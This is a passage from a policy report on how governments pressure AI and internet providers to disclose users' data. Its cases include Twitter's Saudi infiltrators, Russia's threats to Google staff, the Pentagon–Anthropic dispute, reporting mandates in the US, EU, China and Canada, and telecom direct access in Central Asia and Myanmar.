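The criminal case has been slow. Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him in December 2015 and has never stood trial. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered that his sentence be reconsidered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025).

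On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out one charge in the case, that he had falsified an invoice to obstruct the FBI. Prosecutors should have brought it in Seattle, where he made the invoice, and not in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The ruling concerned only where that charge should be tried, so his conviction for acting as a Saudi agent stands.

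Seven years passed between the lookups and the verdict, and prosecutors cannot reach one of the two men. A government can offer money and refuge to the employees it recruits, so fear of prosecution will not stop everyone. Users who are exposed can face long prison sentences. In 2021 a Saudi court sentenced Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker, to 20 years in prison over an anonymous satirical Twitter account. His family believes that the infiltrators exposed him, though no court has established this.

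### Limiting what any employee can see

A provider can make such lookups much harder if its systems show a user's records only to employees assigned to an open case about that user. Under that rule, Alzabarah would have needed to be assigned to thousands of cases. The FBI's 2024 notice recommends similar limits for administrators' accounts. They should have only the access the work requires, for a limited time, and be audited regularly. The notice was written with hackers in mind, but the same limits also help against planted employees, because a hacker who steals an employee's password can do whatever that employee can do.

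Limits on access don't stop an employee from misusing a real case. The provider should therefore log every time anyone opens a record and have a different team, under a different manager, review the logs. The reviewers should check random samples and receive alerts about unusual patterns, such as an employee who keeps opening accounts from one country. This is safer than marking the accounts of journalists and dissidents for extra attention, because a list of those accounts would help a repressive government find its targets.

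Nobody working in a high-risk country should be able to open user data, because police there can walk into the office and order an employee to log in. A government can also pressure employees who work elsewhere by threatening their relatives at home. Keeping people from those countries off review teams for this reason would be unfair to them, and the provider would lose reviewers who can tell a joke from a threat in a language such as Farsi.

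Hiding users' identities from reviewers is a better answer. A reviewer can judge most conversations without knowing whose they are, and a second employee can attach the name once the team has decided to refer the case. AI providers need this more than Twitter did, because their reviewers see messages already selected as alarming. It won't always work, since users often say who they are. Engineers will also sometimes need quick access to the records when something breaks, and the system can allow that while alerting the team that reviews the logs.

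### Arresting local staff

In 2021 allies of Alexei Navalny, the jailed Russian opposition leader, promoted a "smart voting" app meant to unite opposition voters in each constituency behind a single candidate (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). The authorities wanted Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores before September's parliamentary election.

Days before the vote, bailiffs went to Google's Moscow office to collect unpaid fines, according to Good Morning America. Both companies then had to appear before a parliamentary commission, and on the same day the foreign ministry's spokeswoman threatened "barriers" to American business, according to the Atlantic Council. A senior member of parliament said the companies' staff could face criminal charges. Both companies took the app down on the first morning of voting. A person close to Google said officials had threatened to imprison its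 local employees, Fortune (2021) reported.

A Google executive in Moscow was threatened with arrest if the app stayed up past a deadline, according to *Russian pressure against Google and Apple preceded Putin's invasion of Ukraine*, which draws on reporting by the *Washington Post*. The *Post* wrote that Google moved her to a hotel under another name, but the men who had threatened her came to her hotel room door.

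Russia wanted an app removed, but the same threat would also work for getting a list of the app's users, and probably better. The app's removal was public, and the companies drew a good deal of criticism for it. Very few people would have known if they had handed over names. The companies could also have restored the app, but they could not have taken names back from the police.

Some governments make sure they have someone to arrest by requiring internet companies to have a local presence. In 2021 Russia passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices, then listed 13 that had to comply. India's 2021 rules require large social media companies to appoint a compliance officer who lives in India and can be held criminally liable for the company's failures. It is unclear whether such rules would apply to chatbots, but OpenAI and Anthropic both announced Indian offices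 in 2025, so they will have staff there either way.

Courts in democracies also order arrests. In 2016 Brazilian police detained Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice president, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not produced messages in a drug case. Dzodan didn't run WhatsApp and had no power over its data, and WhatsApp said that it did not have the messages. Brazil's courts were independent, and another judge freed him the next day.

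### Threatening the company's revenue

A company's home government rarely needs to arrest anyone to put pressure on it, because it can stop buying from the company and frighten its other customers. The best-documented case is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense over military use of its models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute in which the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might invoke a law to compel it to provide its services. The supply chain risk designation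 is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic's main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million, but the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it, many of them afraid of being associated with it. Keeping government sales small would not have protected Anthropic, because the threat reached customers who had nothing to do with the military.

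The courts have disagreed. The California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But the department had also used a second procurement law, and Anthropic had to challenge that action in Washington. The appeals court there upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

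In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November.

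A provider under similar pressure over user data would have a stronger legal position in one respect. The Department of Defense was free to choose another supplier, but the Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, forbids a provider to hand over conversations just to please a customer. Officials would probably press the company on decisions the Act leaves to it, by asking it to count more situations as emergencies.

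### Three defences compared

A provider can put its data and decisions out of a government's reach, require several people to approve a disclosure, or decide in advance what it will refuse.

| Threat | Decisions and data abroad | Approval split between teams | Refusals agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged emergency request | Little help | Strong | Some help, if the rule requires a call back |
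| Planted employee | Strong against local staff only | Strong | Little help |
| Arrest of local staff | Protects the data, not the staff | Some help | Strong only once staff have left |
| Home state's threat to revenue | Little help | Little help | Some help |

Keeping data and decisions abroad would probably have protected Shi Tao, but it did not help Google in 2021, when the threat to its Moscow staff was meant to pressure whoever could remove the app, wherever they worked. If headquarters will give in to free an employee, a government can use that employee as a hostage, so the best protection is to have as few staff as possible in countries that make such threats.

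Splitting authority between two approvers is inexpensive and works best against deception, because an impostor or a spy has to get past both. It does less against open threats, because the chief executive can overrule both approvers. Putting one of them in another country helps a little. American law can still compel an American company to hand over data it controls abroad, but at least one person who knows about the order would be somewhere the government could not arrest them.

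If a company agrees in advance on what it will refuse, frightened people don't have to decide under a deadline, and governments can see that a threat may not work. But Google was risking an employee's freedom, while Anthropic was risking money. Leaving that woman to go to prison would have been wrong even if a published rule had required it. A company should therefore get its people out before it refuses, and it should not promise refusals in a country where it can't do that.

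A written refusal can also serve as evidence in a dispute with a provider's home state. Lin noted that the government had cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised its product during the two years the company's restrictions had been in place, which made the sudden talk of sabotage hard to believe. The majority in Washington counted the same restrictions against the company. Until the full court decides, a provider can't be sure that American judges will protect it from punishment for keeping a limit the government had already accepted.

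## Laws that require providers to report users

A government that cannot persuade or frighten a provider into reporting users can pass a law requiring it to. The legislature, rather than the company, then sets the threshold for reporting, chooses which authority receives the reports and sets the penalty for failing to report. A company would then break the law by refusing to tell a politicised police force who threatened a minister, a decision it could make under its own policy if reporting were voluntary.

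The United States, the European Union and China all have reporting mandates, but their scopes differ widely. Canada debated for most of 2026 whether to adopt one for violent threats.

### Reporting child sexual abuse material

American law has required online companies to report child sexual abuse material since the late 1990s. A provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards reports to American and foreign police. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* explains that a large provider that fails to report can be fined up to $850,000, and more for repeat violations. The statute leaves the contents of a report to the provider's discretion, although Van Dort's paper says each report must include the full communication.

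Chatbot companies also report under this law. OpenAI sent NCMEC about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, while it refers a few hundred users a quarter to the police.

It is unusually clear what providers must report. The material is illegal in itself, and a reviewer can normally recognise it from the file alone. Software can also match files against digital fingerprints of images people have already identified. None of this is true of a threat, which depends on who wrote it and whether they meant it.

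The law explicitly exempts providers from any duty to monitor users or scan content for the material, so the number of reports a company makes depends heavily on how hard it looks. In 2023 Facebook made about 17.8 million reports and Apple made 267.

### Why the law does not order a search

Congress had a constitutional reason to leave out a duty to search. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a company that searches its own servers for its own reasons can generally give police what it finds. But a private party that searches on the government's behalf counts as the government's agent, so the usual rules on warrants apply. A private party can count as an agent even if the government doesn't require the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed, but didn't require, private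 railways to give their staff, because the government had encouraged the tests and wanted the results.

A law that ordered providers to scan every conversation would very likely make them agents of the state. Each scan would then be a search without a warrant, and judges could exclude the evidence. In 2013 a federal appeals court allowed evidence that AOL had found by scanning, because the law required AOL to report what it found but did not require it to scan.

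In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), however, another appeals court held that the clearing house, NCMEC, was a government entity or agent and that it had conducted a search by opening a user's email. The opinion was by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice. AOL's software had matched one image attached to the email, and an NCMEC analyst then opened the email and three other attachments that nobody at AOL had viewed.

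This doctrine gives users limited protection. Excluding evidence helps a defendant at trial, but a security service that only wants to identify its critics doesn't need admissible evidence. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico, so most users abroad probably can't rely on it.

### What the tipline does to police

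In April 2024, researchers at Stanford University's Internet Observatory, including Pfefferkorn, published a study of the tipline for which they interviewed 66 people from companies, police forces and other organizations. Officers told them that they received far more reports than they could investigate and often couldn't tell which ones were urgent. A report about a man who was abusing a child might contain as little information as one about a man who had shared an old image.

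Many reports lacked basic details about the offender. Others concerned images that people had shared as jokes or in outrage, but that the provider had not marked as such. An estimated 5% to 8% of American reports led to an arrest.

The constitutional rules made the problem harder to fix. NCMEC was wary of telling companies what to look for because its advice might turn them into its agents. If a provider didn't record that an employee had viewed a file, NCMEC and the police might need a warrant to open it.

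Reports that don't lead to arrests aren't necessarily wrong, since many suspects live abroad and many cases stall for lack of staff. But the arrest rate is low even though this mandate covers material that a reviewer can recognise on sight. Reports under a mandate for threats would start with much weaker evidence.

### A tipline for threats

No American federal law requires providers to report threats of violence. Van Dort wants one modelled on the child-protection law. Providers would send a tipline any content their algorithms flag as a serious threat, and a panel of experts would decide which cases to pass to the police.

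An expert panel could be more consistent than a dozen companies that each set their own rules. But if providers sent every flag, the panel would have to sort through more than a thousand innocent people for each real planner, based on the earlier illustrative figures. Under *Ackerman*, the tipline's staff might also need a warrant to read any conversation that nobody at the provider had read. Having the provider's employees read the conversations first would reduce this constitutional problem, but the companies would then be doing the screening that the panel was supposed to take over.

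Evidently, few state chatbot bills require providers to report users to the police. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It sorts their provisions under headings such as disclosure, age checks, harm detection and harm to others, and has no heading for reports to the police, though individual bills may still require them.

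### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, whether past, present or likely. A service that becomes aware of information raising such a suspicion must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. That state can be where the suspected crime takes place, or where the suspect or the victim is. If the service can't tell which state that is, it must inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency, or both. Member states can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act's rules.

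Another article of the Act forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor users, so Article 18 applies only to what a company already knows. According to the Act's preamble, the crimes covered include terrorism, human trafficking and child sexual abuse, and the Act is not a legal basis for profiling users to find offenders.

The European Commission's 2020 proposal limited the duty to "serious" offences and to online platforms, which spread users' posts to the public. The final text dropped the word "serious" and extended the duty to all hosting services, including those that store private material. Van Dort understates the duty's reach by describing it as a rule for large online platforms.

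Without that extension, there would be little reason to think Article 18 covered chatbots, and even with it lawyers can argue either way. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A chatbot company stores prompts, uploaded files and years of conversations, which fits the definition fairly well. But the model's replies don't come from the user, and someone who asks a question wants an answer, not storage. The Commission has considered designating ChatGPT's search function as a very large search engine, but that would not settle whether Article 18 covers chatbots, because the article applies to hosting services.

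If the article covers chatbots, OpenAI's Irish company may have had to inform French authorities directly about the man arrested in Strasbourg, which would have kept the FBI out of the case. But the article makes no exception for a member state whose courts have lost their independence. If a provider suspected a threat against such a state's prime minister, it could lawfully avoid telling the police there only by arguing that the article does not apply to it or that its suspicion is too weak.

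### China's reporting duty

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to "the relevant competent departments". A provider that finds a user engaging in illegal activity through the service must warn the user or restrict or end their access, keep the records and report the activity to the same departments.

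Neither duty applies only when life is in danger, and the range of illegal content is wide. Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. A request for an essay on the Tiananmen Square killings could count as illegal content. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 already required network operators to report prohibited content they found among users' posts.

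The measures require providers to protect users' inputs and not to pass them to others unlawfully, but reports under Article 14 are lawful, so this doesn't protect the users being reported. Anonymity doesn't protect them either, because other Chinese rules require providers of much generative AI to check users' real identities. There are no public figures on how many users the companies report, so they may report fewer than the law requires.

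The laws differ most clearly when applied to the student planning the banned march.

| | US child-protection law | EU Article 18 | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Sexual abuse, trafficking and enticement of children | Suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Illegal content and illegal use of any kind |
| Recipient | A national clearing house | Police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned | "Relevant competent departments" |
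| Outside review before police act | By the clearing house | None required | None required |
| Courts afterwards | Independent | Independent in most member states | Under Communist Party control |
| The student's march | Not reportable | Not reportable unless someone's safety is at risk | Reportable |

Article 18 and the Chinese measures both require providers to report directly to the state, and neither requires a judge to review the report first. They differ in what providers must report and in the courts that a reported person can turn to later. Limits on what must be reported protect the student better than the courts do, because courts can help only after the police have the student's name.

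### Canada's search for a threshold

Canada had considered a mandate before the Tumbler Ridge killings. In 2021 the federal government consulted on an online harms law that included proactive monitoring and mandatory reports to law enforcement on tight deadlines. According to Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, critics warned that it would encourage excessive reporting and surveillance of lawful speech. The government withdrew the idea. Its next bill, in 2024, exempted private messages and specified that operators did not have to search for harmful content, but it lapsed before the 2025 election.

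The killings reopened the question of whether to require providers to report users. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a consistent national threshold for reporting people who plot violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). Federal ministers met OpenAI and demanded changes. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would legislate if the changes did not come "very quickly", The Logic reported.

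Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, supported considering a duty to report but thought it would be very hard to write. She told the Canadian Press that a legal baseline would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI already had. She said a duty to report every suspicion was "just not workable", because police lacked the capacity and the reports would include a lot of harmless behaviour. But she thought the police should hear about a serious concern even when no attack was imminent. Drafting is difficult because a rule that requires imminence could miss another case like Tumbler Ridge, while a rule without that requirement needs some other limit.

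Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposed any duty to report private conversations. He compared a prompt to a search query, a text message or an email, since only the user and the provider normally see it. If the law protects those from routine monitoring, he argued, it should protect prompts too. He wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. His comparison is good on privacy but incomplete on danger, because a chatbot, unlike an email service, can reply to its users with advice.

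Owen and Hayes (2026), of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, agreed in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the law should not start with reporting. They argued that a report is a last resort that works only when harm is already close, whereas a regulator could require safer design much earlier. But they would not leave the threshold for reporting to companies. OpenAI had worried that sending police unannounced to young people's homes could harm them. Owen and Hayes called this concern "not entirely unreasonable" but thought a regulator should oversee how companies weigh it.

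### What Bill C-34 requires

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), known as the Safe Social Media Act, had its first reading on 10 June. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media, large chatbot services and some other sites. It largely follows Geist and the McGill centre, and does not require providers to report users to the police.

Instead, a chatbot company would have to publish a digital safety plan that includes its criteria, "if any," for notifying the police about a risk of death or serious injury. The plan would also have to give the number of notifications and name each agency that received one, so Canadians would learn which police forces OpenAI contacts. The Commission, but not the public, would see the circumstances of each notification. The plan could not contain personal information.

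The Commission must also issue guidelines on when companies "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, and what to send. These would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This wording doesn't require imminence, an identifiable target or any preparation. Unless the Commission narrowed it, companies that followed the guidelines would report more people than they would under the exception for concrete preparation that Cheon and colleagues propose. Companies would still have no reason to report the student under the guidelines, which cover only death and serious bodily harm.

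If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This requirement does not involve sending the conversation to anyone. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Calgary group that wants Parliament to reject the bill, misreads it as a duty to refer conversations to those services, perhaps including the police.

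Hannaford is right that the clause would also require software to analyse every conversation to find the ones it should interrupt. The bill says that nothing in it requires operators to search for "harmful content", but its definition of that term doesn't obviously include a user's confession of suicidal thoughts. Its exemption for private messages covers social media and other online services but not chatbots. Most large providers already scan conversations, so the practical change may be small, but scanning would become a legal obligation.

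The bill also leaves room for regulations to create a reporting duty later. When a user expresses an intention to kill, companies must take any further measures that regulations prescribe. As worded, this could include calling the police. A court might reject such a regulation, because the bill separately requires a review after five years to consider whether to impose a duty to notify. Parliament could remove the doubt by stating that regulations may not create such a duty.

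British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, called the bill a promising step but said it "does fall short" of the reporting threshold the province had asked for, according to the B.C. government. In September the province also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reported.

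By 5 December 2026 the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to start on amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the culture minister, Marc Miller, will largely decide which amendments succeed. Most of the argument has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech, so the rules on police referrals could pass with little scrutiny.

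### Whether mandates invite capture

Critics of mandates fear that governments will extend a duty to report once it exists, and there is some evidence for this. In 2024 Congress added child trafficking and enticement to the American duty, and the EU widened Article 18 before it became law. After Tumbler Ridge, Fraser said the government needed to understand which conversations police were "currently blind to", according to paNOW. Fraser was talking about preventing killings, but a minister could apply the same reasoning to almost any crime.

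Still, the American reporting duty has stayed within crimes against children for more than 25 years, and there is no public sign that anyone has used it against political opponents. It covers a narrow category of conduct that almost nobody defends. "Violence" is a looser category than child sexual abuse material, and "extremism" is much looser, so the American record offers only modest reassurance about requiring providers to report either.

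The evidence for over-reporting is stronger. If missing an attacker costs a company 99 times as much as reporting an innocent user, the company minimizes its expected costs by reporting anyone it thinks has more than a 1% chance of attacking. The economist Előd Takáts modelled a similar problem in banks, which must report suspicious payments, and showed that heavy fines can make banks report so much that the reports become less useful to investigators. Hannaford expects vague duties and penalties to have the same effect on AI companies. Geist (2026) notes in *Everything All At Once* that Bill C-34 sets a maximum administrative penalty of 3% of worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater. That penalty wouldn't apply to a failure to call the police, but a cautious company might report more anyway to impress its regulator.

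Governments also copy each other's laws. In 2017 Germany passed a law that made social networks remove illegal posts quickly or face large fines. Two years later the Danish think tank Justitia counted at least 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar rules, including Russia, Venezuela and Vietnam. Those governments would probably have controlled online speech without a German example, and China's reporting duty was not copied from any democracy. The example mostly gives them an excuse. A provider that refuses to report dissidents in Vietnam can no longer argue that no decent country makes providers report users.

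Defenders of mandates reply that a statute, unlike private discretion, has definitions, courts and a public record. Canada's experience supports them. The ministers who met OpenAI in February demanded a lower reporting threshold without needing a vote, and two days later the company wrote to them describing one. Some of the change predated the meeting, but the episode shows how easily a government could press a company in private for something worse. According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), regulations under the bill would first go through a public comment period. The Department of Justice Canada has already had to list protection from unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill affects (*Bill C-34*, 2026). American courts also limited what NCMEC could open.

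These safeguards depend on the state that provides them. China's measures are a published legal text with definitions, and those definitions make them dangerous. A mandate is also harder to escape than a company's own policy if a bad government replaces a good one. A company can quickly tighten its own reporting threshold, but a statute stays in force, and a new majority can amend it while the company's reporting system keeps running.

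In a country with independent courts, a narrow mandate is therefore probably no easier to capture than a company's private discretion, and easier to monitor. The statute itself would have to limit the reporting duty to serious violence, so that no minister could add categories by regulation, and it would have to leave out any duty to search. It should punish a company for not reporting only if the company knowingly conceals a threat that meets the definition. It should also penalise reckless reports, to give companies a reason not to report everyone out of fear. The regulator also needs some independence. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reports that OpenMedia, a Canadian digital-rights group, asked the heritage committee in November to strengthen the Commission's independence.

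Canada has good reason to wait before going that far, because nobody yet knows how accurate companies' referrals are. The safety plans would supply several years of counts in time for the five-year review. But as drafted, the plans would not have to include the number of reported people who turned out to pose no danger, which is the figure Parliament would most need.

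## Direct state access and the decision to leave a country

Under a reporting mandate, the company finds the user and sends the report. Some governments instead connect their own equipment to a company's systems, or place their own officials at its computers, and take what they want without making a request for each case. There is no public sign that any government has this kind of direct access to the conversations stored by the large American AI providers. But telephone companies have been subject to it for decades, and their experience shows how a company comes to accept it and how hard it is to leave a country afterwards.

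### Interception with and without a request

In ordinary interception, the police bring the phone company an order, and an employee checks it and switches on a tap for the number it names. European technical standards put a formal handover point between the police monitoring centre and the network, so officers receive one suspect's calls and cannot access other customers' calls. The company can reject a defective order, count the orders it receives and, where the law allows, tell the customer.

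With direct access, no order reaches the company. It therefore has no orders to reject or count, and it can't warn a customer because it doesn't know whom the state is watching. Global Network Initiative's *Defining Direct Access* (2021) adds that these arrangements usually extract data in bulk and often rest on secret or vague laws. Direct access can work without advanced technology, as when a law obliges a company to let officials into a building to use a program there.

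A security service with direct access may still be legally required to get a judge's permission, but nobody outside the service can check that it did. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia's interception laws violated the right to privacy. One reason was that the laws let the security services tap phones without showing the operator any authorisation, which the court considered especially open to abuse.

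Democracies have used direct access too. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed that the company had routed a copy of internet traffic into a room in San Francisco that the National Security Agency controlled.

### TeliaSonera's networks

In April 2012 the Swedish public broadcaster SVT reported that TeliaSonera, a Nordic telecom company, had opened its networks to security services in the former Soviet Union. According to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, the company's subsidiaries gave security services a live feed of private communications in Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The documents behind the story showed that the services could also control the networks remotely and access calls, text messages, data and each subscriber's location, according to SVT's *Teliasonera negotiated directly with the Karimov regime* (2012).

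The Local's *TeliaSonera 'profits by helping dictators spy'* (2012) reports that the company's contracts often required direct state access. In Azerbaijan, Belarus and Uzbekistan, it reports, the connection ran through SORM, a system that Russia's security services also use at home.

SVT's *Teliasonera cooperates with oppressive regimes* (2012) describes interviews with opposition politicians, journalists and union members, all TeliaSonera customers whom the police or security services had persecuted. It is hard to prove that a tap led to any particular arrest, because direct access leaves the company without a record of who was watched. The documents are strong evidence that the access existed, and the interviews are weaker evidence of how each service used it.

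The Swedish state owned 37% of TeliaSonera and the Finnish state about 11%. Both governments criticised the company heavily as the story broke, according to Index on Censorship, a free-expression campaign group. The company had accepted the arrangement even though its largest owners were democratic governments.

TeliaSonera, by then renamed Telia, later decided to leave the region. In 2018 it sold its businesses in Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan to buyers that those countries' governments owned or controlled. The sales ended Telia's part in the surveillance, but the subscribers stayed on the same networks, which were now under state control.

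### What Vodafone could publish

Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure report* (2014) covered 29 countries. In most of them, the company controlled the equipment used for interception. In "a small number of countries", the law gave certain agencies their own permanent link to the network, so Vodafone received no interception demands there. Agencies in a small number of countries had the same kind of access to stored records of who had called whom.

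Vodafone did not name these countries. The *Guardian* put the number at about six, according to Access Now, a digital-rights group. Some countries make it a crime even to reveal that interception systems exist, and Vodafone feared for its staff. The few employees who handled demands were not allowed to discuss them with their managers, so headquarters could not know everything that happened on the company's networks.

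Counts of interception demands are easy to misread. A state with direct access to a network can listen to everyone without sending the operator any demands, so the operator could truthfully report zero. Vodafone reported 7,677 demands in the Czech Republic and no figure for Egypt, where it believed that publishing one would probably break the law.

Vodafone limited the damage by designing its networks so that agencies could reach only communications inside their own country. AI providers should do the same. If a provider keeps all its users' conversations in one shared system, giving one government a direct link to it could expose users everywhere.

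### Telenor in Myanmar

Telenor, a telecom company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, won a licence in Myanmar in 2013 and had about 19 million customers there by 2017. Reuters later found that in the months before the 2021 coup, when an elected government still shared power with the army, the authorities secretly ordered telecom and internet companies to install equipment that would let the army listen in freely.

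Myanmar's army seized full power on 1 February 2021. Telenor at first published the orders it received, but two weeks later announced that it could no longer do so. The junta made Telenor block websites and social media and hand over data about individual customers. Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026) report in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*, published by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, that the data included names, addresses, identity numbers, call logs and last known locations. Telenor has admitted that it never refused a demand, and internal documents show that it knew its customers' lives were at risk.

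Phyo Zeya Thaw, a former member of parliament who had joined the resistance, was one of those customers. The authorities imprisoned him a few weeks after Telenor handed over his data, and later hanged him. The timing suggests a link but does not prove one, since the army had other ways of finding people.

Telenor announced on 8 July 2021 that it would sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment firm. The price was $105 million (Potkin, 2021, *Norway's Telenor says Myanmar unit sale plan followed junta's pressure on surveillance*). In September, Telenor wrote that staying would have required it to activate the interception equipment, which it could not do while keeping to its principles and protecting its staff. It also feared breaching European sanctions.

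The sale then stalled while the junta looked for a local buyer to take part, according to Reuters' *Telenor sale of Myanmar unit stalls as junta seeks local buyer participation*. It closed in March 2022, 13 months after the coup. Customer data passed to Shwe Byain Phyu, a company linked to the military, according to SOMO's *Telenor faces legal action over human rights abuses in Myanmar*. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, had opposed the sale on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar. Telenor had left to avoid switching on the army's equipment, but the sale gave the equipment and the records to a buyer that the army could trust.

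In July 2021, SOMO complained to the Norwegian National Contact Point, which applies the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Mediation failed, and in December 2025 the body's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025) concluded that Telenor's checks on human-rights risks had fallen short. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, quotes its finding that Telenor put its employees' security first and did almost nothing to reduce the danger to its users. Telenor could, for example, have helped them keep their messages private. The statement is not binding, and Telenor (2025) disagreed with several of its conclusions.

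In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit filed a class action in Norway seeking about €9,000 for each customer whose data Telenor shared, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Telenor lawsuit (re sharing customers' data with Myanmar's military government)*. The non-profit alleges that Telenor explicitly recommended compliance in some cases. In September a district court allowed the case to proceed on behalf of at least 1,253 people, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. Telenor had appealed by 18 October, arguing that the conditions for a class action were not met. The courts have not yet considered whether Telenor acted unlawfully.

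Two days before the district court's decision became public, Norwegian police searched Telenor's headquarters. They suspect the company of complicity in crimes against humanity and of transferring sanctioned surveillance equipment without a permit, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). Telenor is a formal suspect, a status that comes before any indictment. No individual is under investigation. In October, a customer filed a complaint against Norway with the authority that monitors its compliance with European rules, saying the country had failed to protect his data during the sale, according to Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026).

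Telenor argues that its employees risked prison, torture or death if they disobeyed. *Authorities raid Telenor offices* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the police lawyer Espen Hjelmeland Hanken accepted that the situation was extremely demanding, but said the threshold for justifying the disclosures in such a serious case was "very high". Telenor's defence is strongest for individual orders that arrived after the coup, when an employee could have been killed for refusing. It explains much less about why the company still had so much to hand over, or why it did so little to warn its customers.

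### What a better exit would have done

Jan Magne Langseth, the claimants' lawyer, argues that Telenor should have deleted all sensitive data before it sold the business. By the summer of 2021, that would have been dangerous. The junta would probably have treated mass deletion as sabotage, and the employees who feared prison for refusing an order would have had to carry it out.

Telenor had safer opportunities to protect its customers earlier. A buyer of a phone company needs to know who the customers are and how much credit they have, but not whom they called last year. From the day it entered the market, Telenor could have kept call and location records only for the shortest time the law and billing allowed, so that routine deletion would already have removed most of them. When it received the secret order to install interception equipment, it could have moved the remaining records, and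 the people able to open them, out of the country. It could also have given customers general advice on safer ways to communicate before the army was in a position to forbid it.

Closing the network would have been worse for many people than selling it. Activists relied on Telenor's service, and the army could have seized the equipment anyway. Telenor (2024) called the sale "the least detrimental option", and it may have been, among the choices left by July 2021. A company that plans its exit early, as the Norwegian National Contact Point also advises, has more choices.

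### How an AI provider could give a state direct access

A phone company needs masts and exchanges where its customers live, but a chatbot can answer someone in Yangon from a server in Oregon. Encryption hides messages in transit, so a state that taps its own national network can learn that somebody used a chatbot but not what they wrote. To read the conversations, it has to reach the user's device or the provider's systems. An AI provider therefore has more control over state access than Telenor did, unless it gives up that control by building infrastructure in the country.

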